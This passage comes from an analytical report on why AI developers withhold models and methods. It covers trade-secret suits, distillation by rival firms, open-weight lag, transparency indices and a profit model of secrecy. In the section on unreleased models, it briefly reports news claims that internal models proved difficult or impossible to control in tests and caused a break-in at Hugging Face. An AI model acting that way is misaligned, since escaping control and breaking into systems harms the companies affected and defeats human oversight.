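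xAI tried again with claims about one engineer, Xuechen Li, and lost in June. Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging the theft of trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. The judge did not allow another attempt, which she called "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked her to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

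A company in xAI's position needs evidence of what happened inside its rival, which it rarely has before a case starts but criminal investigators can sometimes find. Li also faces a criminal case, in which the FBI is trying to show that he stole trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, said in February, before the final dismissal, that if the FBI succeeded, the question in the civil suit would become what OpenAI knew and when. In an earlier case, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

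Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. Because the dispute is about consumer devices, it provides little evidence of how well the law protects training methods. The law seems better suited to punishing people who copy files than to keeping researchers from using what they remember.

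### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can also learn from a competitor's product without hiring anyone. It can train its own model on the outputs of the competitor's model, a method called distillation, so that its model acquires some of the same abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission has led to disputes.

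In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

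Responding to an earlier accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. The state-run Global Times published his comments in an article by Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Both sides could be partly right, since distillation can be common and still break a supplier's terms of service. The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models gained from them, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies have measured this, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

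Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so distillation alone would not have closed the gap. DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, but a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output for this training, while MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude.

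A developer can sell access to a model while keeping its method secret, but distillation weakens this protection. A customer who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train another model that reproduces part of the capability, without learning the original method. The surest defence is to sell access only to selected customers or to nobody, so distillation gives developers a reason to withhold their best models even when selling them would be profitable.

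### How far behind open-weight models are

The best public evidence on how fast capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely. In its latest overall comparison, covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier of released models by four months on average. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. The 2026 lag grew to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher outright.

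The lag varies by skill. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In September such models were about seven months behind on a visual furniture-assembly test. Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months for a model released in June, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier ones. There is no clear trend, since the overall lag seems to have grown slightly while the cyber lag shrank.

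Open-weight developers may also look closer than they are because they tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. The gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1.

Distillation makes the lag a poor measure of the gap in methods. Suppose a leader finds a new training method and releases a model that scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. Four months later, a follower that has trained on that model's answers also reaches 150. The measured lag is four months, but the follower may still not know the method and could not have built the leader's model by itself. If the leader stopped selling access to its models, the lag might grow to reflect how long the follower needs to work out such methods alone.

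The lag can also exaggerate the gap in methods, because open-weight developers usually have less computing power. A developer that fully understood the leader's method might still need months to get enough of it for a training run that matches the result. The figures are therefore a better measure of how soon a capability becomes widely available than of how long a secret lasts. A large closed competitor could catch up sooner than any open-weight developer.

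All these lags start from a model's release, but the developer may have been using the model internally before then. If a developer uses a model for six months before selling access, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the developer has been ahead of open-weight developers for ten months. Delaying the release by another three months would probably extend that lead by about as long, because followers couldn't learn from the announcement or copy the model's answers until then.

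## What AI developers have withheld so far

Outsiders rarely know how long a developer kept a model private before releasing it. They know more about which methods developers stopped publishing, because anyone can compare a developer's earlier and later papers.

### Methods, from open papers to the GPT-4 report

According to Semafor, large technology companies attracted academics for about a decade partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Google published the transformer in 2017, and a year later it released the code and weights of BERT, a language model it later used in its search engine. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights private, though its paper still gave the model's size, design and sources of training text.

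Some important results stayed inside companies. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured spending a growing computing budget on much bigger models rather than on more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the rule in March 2022, but according to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the better balance. Anyone who followed the published rule in the meantime wasted computing power. Neither company necessarily decided to conceal the correction. Writing a paper takes work, and a company that gains nothing from publishing may not bother.

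OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, described test results and safety work, but OpenAI explicitly chose to leave out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for now, though he expected safety to matter more later. Two months after the GPT-4 report, Google left the size of PaLM 2 out of its report on that model, although it had disclosed the size of the first PaLM the year before.

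DeepMind later toughened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report recounted in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. If a rival needs about three months to train a model with a technique it has just read about, as Epoch AI estimates, the embargo extends DeepMind's head start from three months to nine, unless the rival finds the technique independently.

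OpenAI began withholding a new kind of information in September 2024, when it released o1 and showed customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning, although it charged them for the full text. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. On safety, it argued that the reasoning helps staff catch misbehaviour only if training never pushes the model to make the text presentable, and that it did not want to show the public the unpolished text.

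The safety argument explains why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from ordinary users, but not why it would hide it from safety researchers. OpenAI did later let METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, read some of its models' reasoning. The competitive argument applies to anyone who might copy the model. DeepSeek trained small models on R1's output, which included its full reasoning. A rival that collected answers from o1 got only the conclusions and a summary, which are much less useful for training.

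Developers can also keep quiet about what failed. Buck thinks OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up one kind of training, in which a model practises long tasks by trial and error, would not be enough for massive gains. A rival that doesn't know this may spend heavily to find out. Hiding a failure doesn't reduce the developer's sales, so even a company that sells all its best models has reason to do it.

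### Models that existed before the public knew

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, according to Buck. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI spent six of those months on safety work and testing. But people outside the company were already using GPT-4 before its release through Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft launched a new version of Bing in February 2023 and revealed that it ran on GPT-4 only five weeks later, on the day OpenAI released the model. And when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, rivals rushed to match it, although OpenAI had already built a better model that it hadn't released.

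The ten-month figure for o1 is less solid. Buck counts from November 2023, when the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, to the release in September 2024. The project was still research in 2023, so OpenAI probably spent many of those months building o1 rather than holding back a finished model. The project was also only partly secret. Readers of those reports knew that OpenAI had a promising project in mathematical reasoning, but not how it worked or how far it would go.

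Buck has also guessed that, for someone trying to make AI safer, access to everything an employee of a leading developer knows would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median view of the company staff Buck asked was similar. The estimate is relative to what a well-connected researcher already hears through friends and rumours, so an ordinary outsider is further behind. It also covers only how useful the information is for safety, and a rival developer would place more value on other things, such as training methods.

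The gap may be wider than that now. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have made public, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Researchers have found the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and deploy future ones only internally. Some want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

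An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. In these statements, neither spokesperson disputed that their company has stronger models than it sells.

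The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is their judgment rather than a measurement. Employees who worry about safety may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who don't. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only days earlier, and rumours of a powerful hidden model can please investors. But these sources were not promoting their employers. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared those executives would put profit before safety.

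Mills says some people see a middle course in which companies keep their best models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Buck expects developers to shift to finished applications for commercial reasons, and the result would look much the same. Customers could not tell whether a developer had acted out of fear or self-interest.

### Access for some customers and not others

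OpenAI first withheld a language model as too dangerous to release in February 2019, when it published a paper on GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By August, two computer science graduates had built and published a model of the same size. OpenAI had disclosed how GPT-2 worked, so withholding the weights delayed others only until someone spent the money to train a copy. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, which makes a commercial motive less likely than in later cases.

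Anthropic's Mythos models are the most important recent case. Anthropic published test results for the first one but did not plan to release it. It has since moved to selective access. According to its announcement of 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

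OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model to vetted users at about the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Both companies are now withholding particular skills instead of whole models. This form of caution costs them less because they can still sell everything else the model does, so it may become the usual arrangement. Fable 5.2 also ranked first that week on an index of public models, so Anthropic was not withholding general ability that customers could have bought elsewhere, though it may still have had something better in-house.

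Selective access also has the commercial side benefit of making it harder for rivals to collect answers for distillation, because a developer can monitor an approved customer more easily than one of thousands of anonymous accounts. This protects only the restricted version, and rivals can still try to copy most of the model's abilities through the public one.

### Results without the model

Both companies have shown the public what some of their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had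 given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

Mathematics is well suited to this kind of display because other people can check a proof line by line while learning almost nothing about how the developer trained the model that wrote it. The developer therefore avoids much of Arrow's disclosure problem. An investor who could not otherwise value a secret model can see that it solved a famous problem without learning how to build a similar model.

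Announcing such a model shows competitors that it is possible, which helped them catch up after o1. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently valued the attention more than the advantage of surprise, or assumed that their rivals were close behind anyway. Their behaviour counts against the prediction that a leading developer would hide the existence of its best models for fear of alarming rivals and governments. A company with that fear would not announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a developer might publicise a model's mathematical ability while saying little about how much the same model speeds up AI research.

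### Which motives fit which cases

In some of these cases, a developer that cared only about profit would have acted differently from one that cared only about safety:

| What the developer withheld | What profit alone would suggest | What safety alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training details of GPT-4 | Withhold them all | Withhold those that help others build dangerous models |
| Reasoning text of o1 | Hide it from anyone who might copy it | Hide it from the public but show it to safety researchers |
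| DeepMind's strategic papers, for six months | Delay them | Publish the harmless ones now and hold the dangerous ones for longer |
| Access to the first Mythos model | Sell it, unless it earns more in-house | Restrict it |
| Models kept for internal deployment | Use them as much as possible | Limit the company's own use as well |

DeepMind's embargo is the clearest sign of a commercial motive. A six-month delay suits commercial aims better than safety ones, because a technique that gives Google a lead may lose most of its exclusive value in that time, while a dangerous technique usually remains dangerous. Nolan also says the purpose is to keep competitors from benefiting from DeepMind's research.

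The Mythos models are the best evidence of caution. Anthropic announced a model but did not sell it, though customers would probably have paid for it. Publicity was valuable but is a weak explanation, since Anthropic could have had it and the sales together. A shortage of processors is harder to rule out, since the most capable models tend to be expensive to run and a company that can't serve all its customers loses little by describing the delay as caution. But in November Anthropic sold the same underlying model to everyone with its abilities in cybersecurity and biology restricted. A company worried about cost would have limited how much customers used the model rather than which subjects they asked about.

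Cost explains some decisions to withhold a model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and charged software developers $75 per million tokens sent and $150 per million received. Less than two months later, it announced that it would end their access in July because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did similar work. An AI company may therefore keep an expensive model in-house, perhaps to train smaller ones, without wanting to hide anything.

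The best evidence of caution about a model kept for internal deployment is what the company allows its own staff to do. Anthropic's delay to pretraining counts as such evidence, because it postponed the company's own use of the model as well as its customers'. But both companies also use unreleased models for ambitious research, so they do not consider them too dangerous to run. Keeping a model internal has not always contained it. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

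Preventing theft is a separate motive from safety, and it explains different decisions. A developer that fears spies will guard its weights, code and reasoning text, but has no reason to withhold test results. This pattern fits how Anthropic treated the first Mythos model, but it also fits a company protecting its profits, since thieves and competitors want the same things.

Developers may also withhold information because it is embarrassing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship open-weight model of 2025, and that Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5. Llama 4 had disappointed many users, and in May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the largest version because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. An outsider who knew only that Meta was holding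 back its largest model might have guessed that it was too good to share. Secrecy was not a reliable sign of success among hedge funds either, since some secretive funds lost heavily in 2008.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the questions used to test its models. Training on those questions inflates a model's scores, so a developer that measured the overlap might have to admit that its published scores were too high. Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from disclosing details about their data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and a developer that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. A company's silence about its data is therefore weak evidence that it has found a better way to train models.

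### What the transparency measures count

Two yearly projects try to measure disclosure across the industry, and both have recorded a decline. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and scored 13 of them. The average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

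The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. A company can also lose points because it didn't submit a report about itself. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted one, and many revealed new facts in doing so. For the 2025 edition, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

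Some individual declines are too large to explain this way. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral's from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost between two and six. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

The index only partly supports the idea that companies closest to the frontier are the most secretive because they gain the most from exclusivity. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to businesses and do not compete for the lead, so they have fewer advances to protect, though their customers may also demand more documentation. But the large American developers scored in the middle, well above Midjourney and Mistral, which have less of a lead to protect. The researchers suspect that the large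 companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see no reward for a very good one.

The index is also a poor measure of hidden capability advances. Only three of its 100 indicators cover training methods, compared with 20 on data and nine on computing. Nearly all the indicators concern the developer's released flagship model. One covers whether the developer discloses a roadmap of future models, but a developer with a far stronger model in its own data centre could say nothing about it and lose at most a point or so.

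*Research and Development* (2026), part of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index survey, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Epoch AI chose them because they advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code and only four with fully open code. In 2020, about as many models had open code as had none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, the amount of data or the training time for several of their largest models.

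This count may have changed because companies became more secretive, or because more of the listed models now come from companies and fewer from universities, which have more reason to share code. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models in 2025, and academia produced one. Separating the two explanations would require following the same developers over time, as the transparency index does for its six companies. The list also can't include models that their developers have never mentioned.

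Developers of open-weight models withhold methods too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Buck also says these developers keep their mix of training data secret, though he does not think it matters much for safety. By contrast, a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of its national model. It was spending public money and had no commercial lead to defend.

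### What secrecy may have cost DeepMind in staff

Stern's finding that scientists accept lower pay to publish suggests that a company that restricts publication will find it harder to hire and keep researchers. DeepMind has tightened its publication rules and lost many well-known researchers. Nolan reports results from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information gathered in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left.

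Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the losses coincided with the stricter publication rules, but staff may have had other reasons to leave. Current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the attraction of owning shares in companies about to go public. Google had meanwhile reorganised the laboratory around its Gemini products, and one former engineer said that people who had joined to do research "suddenly" had to build products. Someone with that complaint might have left even if DeepMind had let them publish everything.

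Departing DeepMind staff did not generally move to more open companies. Over the previous 12 months, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to choose Anthropic or OpenAI. Secrecy could still have contributed to the departures indirectly. While DeepMind offered more freedom than its rivals, it could keep people who had better-paid offers elsewhere. Once it became about as secretive as the others, it had to compete on money and shares.

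Growth rates also explain part of the difference between the companies, because a fast-growing company has many arrivals for each departure. Suppose two companies each start with 100 researchers and lose ten in a year. One grows by 27%, DeepMind's average rate since 2022, so it hires 37 people, or 3.7 for each departure. The other grows by 152%, Anthropic's rate, so it hires 162, or about 16 for each departure. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic in 2025 was 22. Most of the gap could therefore exist even if researchers at both companies were equally content.

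A better test would compare DeepMind staff who work on generative AI with those who don't, since the embargo covered only papers on generative AI. Zeki's figures give some support to the secrecy explanation. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left over the year but 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind grew stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science. But rivals probably made their highest offers to language-model specialists, which would produce the same pattern.

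## Which advances developers would withhold, by type

A developer that keeps an advance secret gives up the potential benefits of selling or publishing it, including an easier time hiring researchers. A simple estimate can compare the two choices for different kinds of advance.

Suppose an advance earns its developer v dollars a month for as long as rivals lack it, and that rivals match it with probability p each month. The developer earns v in the first month. It earns v again in the second month if rivals haven't caught up, which has probability 1 − p, in the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The total is the advance's expected exclusive value:

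v + v(1 − p) + v(1 − p)² + … = v/p

The lead lasts 1/p months on average. If p is 0.1, the developer can expect to have the advance to itself for ten months.

Disclosure changes both v and p. It may also bring a one-off benefit, b, from easier hiring, cheaper funding and a better reputation. A developer that wants the most profit should hide the advance if

vₛ/pₛ > vₒ/pₒ + b

where s stands for secret and o for open, meaning published or sold. A saving that continues after rivals catch up appears on neither side, because the developer keeps it either way. For a model on sale, vₒ includes whatever the developer still gains by using the model itself. Selling usually reduces that gain, since customers take up processors.

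Rivals can match an advance by discovering it independently, hiring people who know it, stealing it or copying it from the product. These count towards p only when the rival is in the same business. Former DeepMind scientists have joined the trading firms Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*, and another trading firm, Hudson River Trading, has lost several employees to OpenAI. Hudson River Trading has also hired from OpenAI, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading hires former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI*. An engineer who takes a training method from OpenAI to a trading firm doesn't help OpenAI's competitors for customers, so the move barely raises p unless the method spreads further.

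Researchers' pay gives a rough idea of how large b might be. According to Hedgeweek, recruiters estimate that machine-learning PhDs earn $450,000–650,000 in their first year, and AI developers compete with trading firms for them by offering more public recognition and possible gains on shares. If that recognition let a developer pay 300 researchers $100,000 less per year each, the developer would save $30 million annually.

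The estimate assumes constant profit, which is unrealistic. Profits can collapse for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Jane Street had gone about ten years without a losing month before it lost nearly $15 billion in July 2026, according to 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026). The loss came partly from a stake in an AI hedge fund and partly from wrong bets on Asian shares. For AI, profit growth may matter more than the risk of collapse. If the profit from a secret grew by 5% a month, a secret with p = 0.1 would be worth about 18 times its initial monthly profit instead of ten times.

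The estimate also treats a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. Discounting future profit by 1% a month lowers the value of a secret that lasts an average of 20 months by 16%, but lowers the value of a two-month lead by only 1%. The estimate assumes a single decision-maker who cares only about profit, whereas founders, staff, investors and officials often disagree.

### Four examples with invented numbers

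The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works. The calculations for the coding and price-forecasting models leave out b.

| Advance | Value if secret | Value if published or sold | Better choice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | $20 million ÷ 0.1 = $200 million | $20 million ÷ 0.5 + $30 million = $70 million | Hide | Rivals find it within about 3.5 months anyway |
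| Coding model | $50 million ÷ 0.1 = $500 million | $400 million ÷ 0.2 = $2 billion | Sell | Internal use earns over $200 million a month |
| Price-forecasting model | $100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion | $60 million ÷ 0.5 = $120 million | Hide | Sales earn over $1 billion a month |
| System that automates AI research | $500 million ÷ 0.1 = $5 billion | $400 million ÷ 0.2 = $2 billion, plus b | Hide | b exceeds $3 billion |

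For the two models that customers would buy, p is 0.2, which gives a five-month lead. This is close to the four-month lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models.

Whether a developer gains by withholding the training method depends heavily on its size. A small developer might save only $2 million a month from the same method. If b stayed at $30 million, secrecy would be worth $20 million to it and publication $34 million. Large developers therefore have reason to hide methods that small ones publish. Even the large developer would gain more by publishing a minor method that saved it less than $3.75 million a month.

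The coding model and the research system would earn the same amount from customers, and rivals would match them equally fast. They differ only in how much they help the developer's own work. Leaving b aside, the developer should sell a model until that help is worth more than $200 million a month, then hide it. A series of ordinary improvements could push a model past this point, so a developer might stop selling its best model without a sudden breakthrough.

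The decision to hide the price-forecasting model is the hardest to reverse. If sales still earned $60 million a month, they would have to stay profitable for nearly three years, instead of two months, to match the developer's potential trading profits. Sales are unlikely to stay profitable that long once other traders have the forecasts. Trading firms are also getting faster at checking published ideas. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a member of Ken Griffin's staff at the hedge fund Citadel had built an AI system to reproduce and verify academic finance papers, work that Citadel's researchers do routinely.

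For the research system, a modest change in investors' valuation of the developer could make b larger than $3 billion. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about whether a company could secretly use AI to speed up its own research, mentions that OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single month in 2025. If a developer raises that much at a valuation of $400 billion, including the new money, investors receive 10% of the company. If they value it at $370 billion because they don't know about the secret system, they receive 10.8%. The existing owners give up an extra 0.8% of a company that is really worth $400 billion, or about $3.2 billion.

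A developer could avoid some of this loss by telling a few investors in confidence, at the risk of a leak. But it may need a lot of money: the post's main guess is that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI extremely quickly, would cost $10–100 billion. A developer that cannot pay this from its own profits would find secrecy expensive.

Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. According to the post, a few human scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, and a company could monitor everything those workers do and erase their memories. If this halved p to 0.05, the secret would be worth $10 billion, and b would have to exceed $8 billion to justify selling. The post still describes a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely". Developers may need customers' use of a model to train the next one, and large data centres are hard to hide.

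### What trading firms do with their own AI

Trading firms already behave much as the price-forecasting example suggests. Jane Street and Hudson River Trading train large models in their own data centres to forecast prices. According to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, they do this because general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Mythos, are not good enough at turning years of market data into a forecast for the next two minutes.

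A forecast also has to arrive in time to trade on. Some of Jane Street's strategies must respond in under 100 nanoseconds, and large language models are far slower. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading says such models predict well one minute ahead but are too slow for those predictions to be profitable. Both firms therefore look for the best balance of accuracy and speed.

Quantitative trading firms spend heavily on computing power for AI. In April 2026 Jane Street committed about $6 billion to CoreWeave, which rents out such computing power (CoreWeave, 2026). That contract and a later one with Crusoe, a similar company, are reportedly worth $19 billion together (McMurray, *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*). Jane Street runs tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips most developers use to train AI, and expects to have hundreds of thousands soon. It is also reportedly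 looking for new data centres to train its own price-forecasting models (杨, *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*).

These firms are open about their hardware. McMurray compiled the ranking from their websites and job advertisements, where XTX Markets, for example, claims to have more than 25,000 GPUs. Advertising their computing power helps firms attract researchers without revealing which trades make money. Citadel Securities even told Bloomberg that Google's AI chips are more powerful than GPUs and 30% cheaper, which gave away little advantage because rivals can rent the same chips.

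The firms' disclosures about their software are similarly harmless. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) counts 79 publicly described uses of AI at more than 40 financial companies. At a conference in October, Citadel Securities described a system that flags internal projects likely to run into trouble, and Two Sigma described one that tracks who owns each AI agent. Jane Street's podcast, Signals and Threads, discusses how hard it is to train models on small amounts of noisy data in markets that keep changing, a problem its competitors also know about.

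Firms that manage clients' money have more reason to publicise results. Bridgewater has raised more than $5 billion for a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. A person familiar with the figures told Bloomberg that the fund gained 11% in 2025 (republished in Fortune, 2026). AQR's multistrategy fund gained 19.6% that year, so machine learning didn't put Bridgewater's fund ahead of every other quantitative fund.

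### Whether AI developers trade for themselves

No leading AI developer has announced that it trades on its models' forecasts, and there is no good public evidence that one does so secretly, though a successful secret trader would leave little. Developers' known dealings with finance are mostly sales. According to 金融界's *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI* (2026), Anthropic was working with the hedge fund Millennium in August 2026 on an AI risk analyst to assist human risk managers. According to AI Street, Anthropic also sells a version of Claude for financial companies that can summarise earnings calls and debug code for financial models. Neither product requires Anthropic to reveal a profitable price forecast.

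DeepSeek has the closest known link to a trading firm, High-Flyer, through its founder. High-Flyer returned 56.6% on average in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). It ranked second among large Chinese quantitative managers, behind Ningbo Lingjun, which gained over 70%. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) notes that High-Flyer uses its own AI to predict markets. High-Flyer's returns therefore don't show whether DeepSeek's models helped.

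Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, spends about $18 million a year on Claude but still lost 65% in one quarter (Duprey, 2026, *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*). The fund had bet heavily on AI-related shares. Under pressure from its lenders, it sold its public shareholdings to Citadel at a discount (International Business Times, 2026, *A Former OpenAI Employee Built A $45 Billion Fortune From AI*). This loss is weak evidence of what a secret, much stronger model could earn. But any rival can buy the same access to Claude, so access alone gives the fund no exclusive advantage.

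General models do help with parts of a trading firm's work. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) reports that by March 2026 these models had become good enough at mathematics to plausibly assist quantitative research. A developer can't easily remove this skill from a model it sells to mathematicians and programmers. But it could sell the general model and keep a specialised forecasting model for itself, so it wouldn't necessarily have to hide its best general model in order to trade.

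Mollick's prediction that the first superhuman AI would stay secret depends on the general model being an excellent forecaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that selling such a model would earn the developer a profit of $2 billion a month and that p is 0.2. The sales would then be worth $10 billion. If a trading secret lasted 20 months on average, trading would have to earn more than $500 million a month to be worth more. For comparison, Blockworks puts Jane Street's profit in the first quarter of 2026 at $10.3 billion, or about $3.4 billion a month.

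But 20 months is probably too long. The developer's advantage would end when a competitor built an equally good model and sold it to other traders. If that took five months on average, trading would have to earn more than $2 billion a month, well over half of Jane Street's profit. The developer would also need capital and fast connections to exchanges. Mollick's prediction is therefore more plausible for a developer with a long lead than for one with close rivals.

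Even a trading firm can gain a lot by investing in a developer that sells its models. Jane Street bought nearly $100 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024. According to *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* (桦林舞王, 2026), the shares' paper value had grown more than 50-fold by mid-2026. Investors evidently expected selling AI to become very profitable.

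A developer could also trade on knowledge of its own launches, without a forecasting model. In *The AI Whateverpocalypse Trade*, Levine (2026) jokingly suggests that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launch an AI application for, say, tax planning and smirk when television interviewers ask whether it will put financial advisers out of business. A developer that had already bet against the threatened companies' shares could profit when the shares fell. It would want to keep the application secret only until the launch, and then publicize it as widely as possible.

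### Likely treatment of each type

The table applies the same reasoning to seven types of advance at a leading developer. The confidence ratings are judgments. High means that at least four in five leading developers would probably act as shown, medium means about two in three, and low means only slightly more than half.

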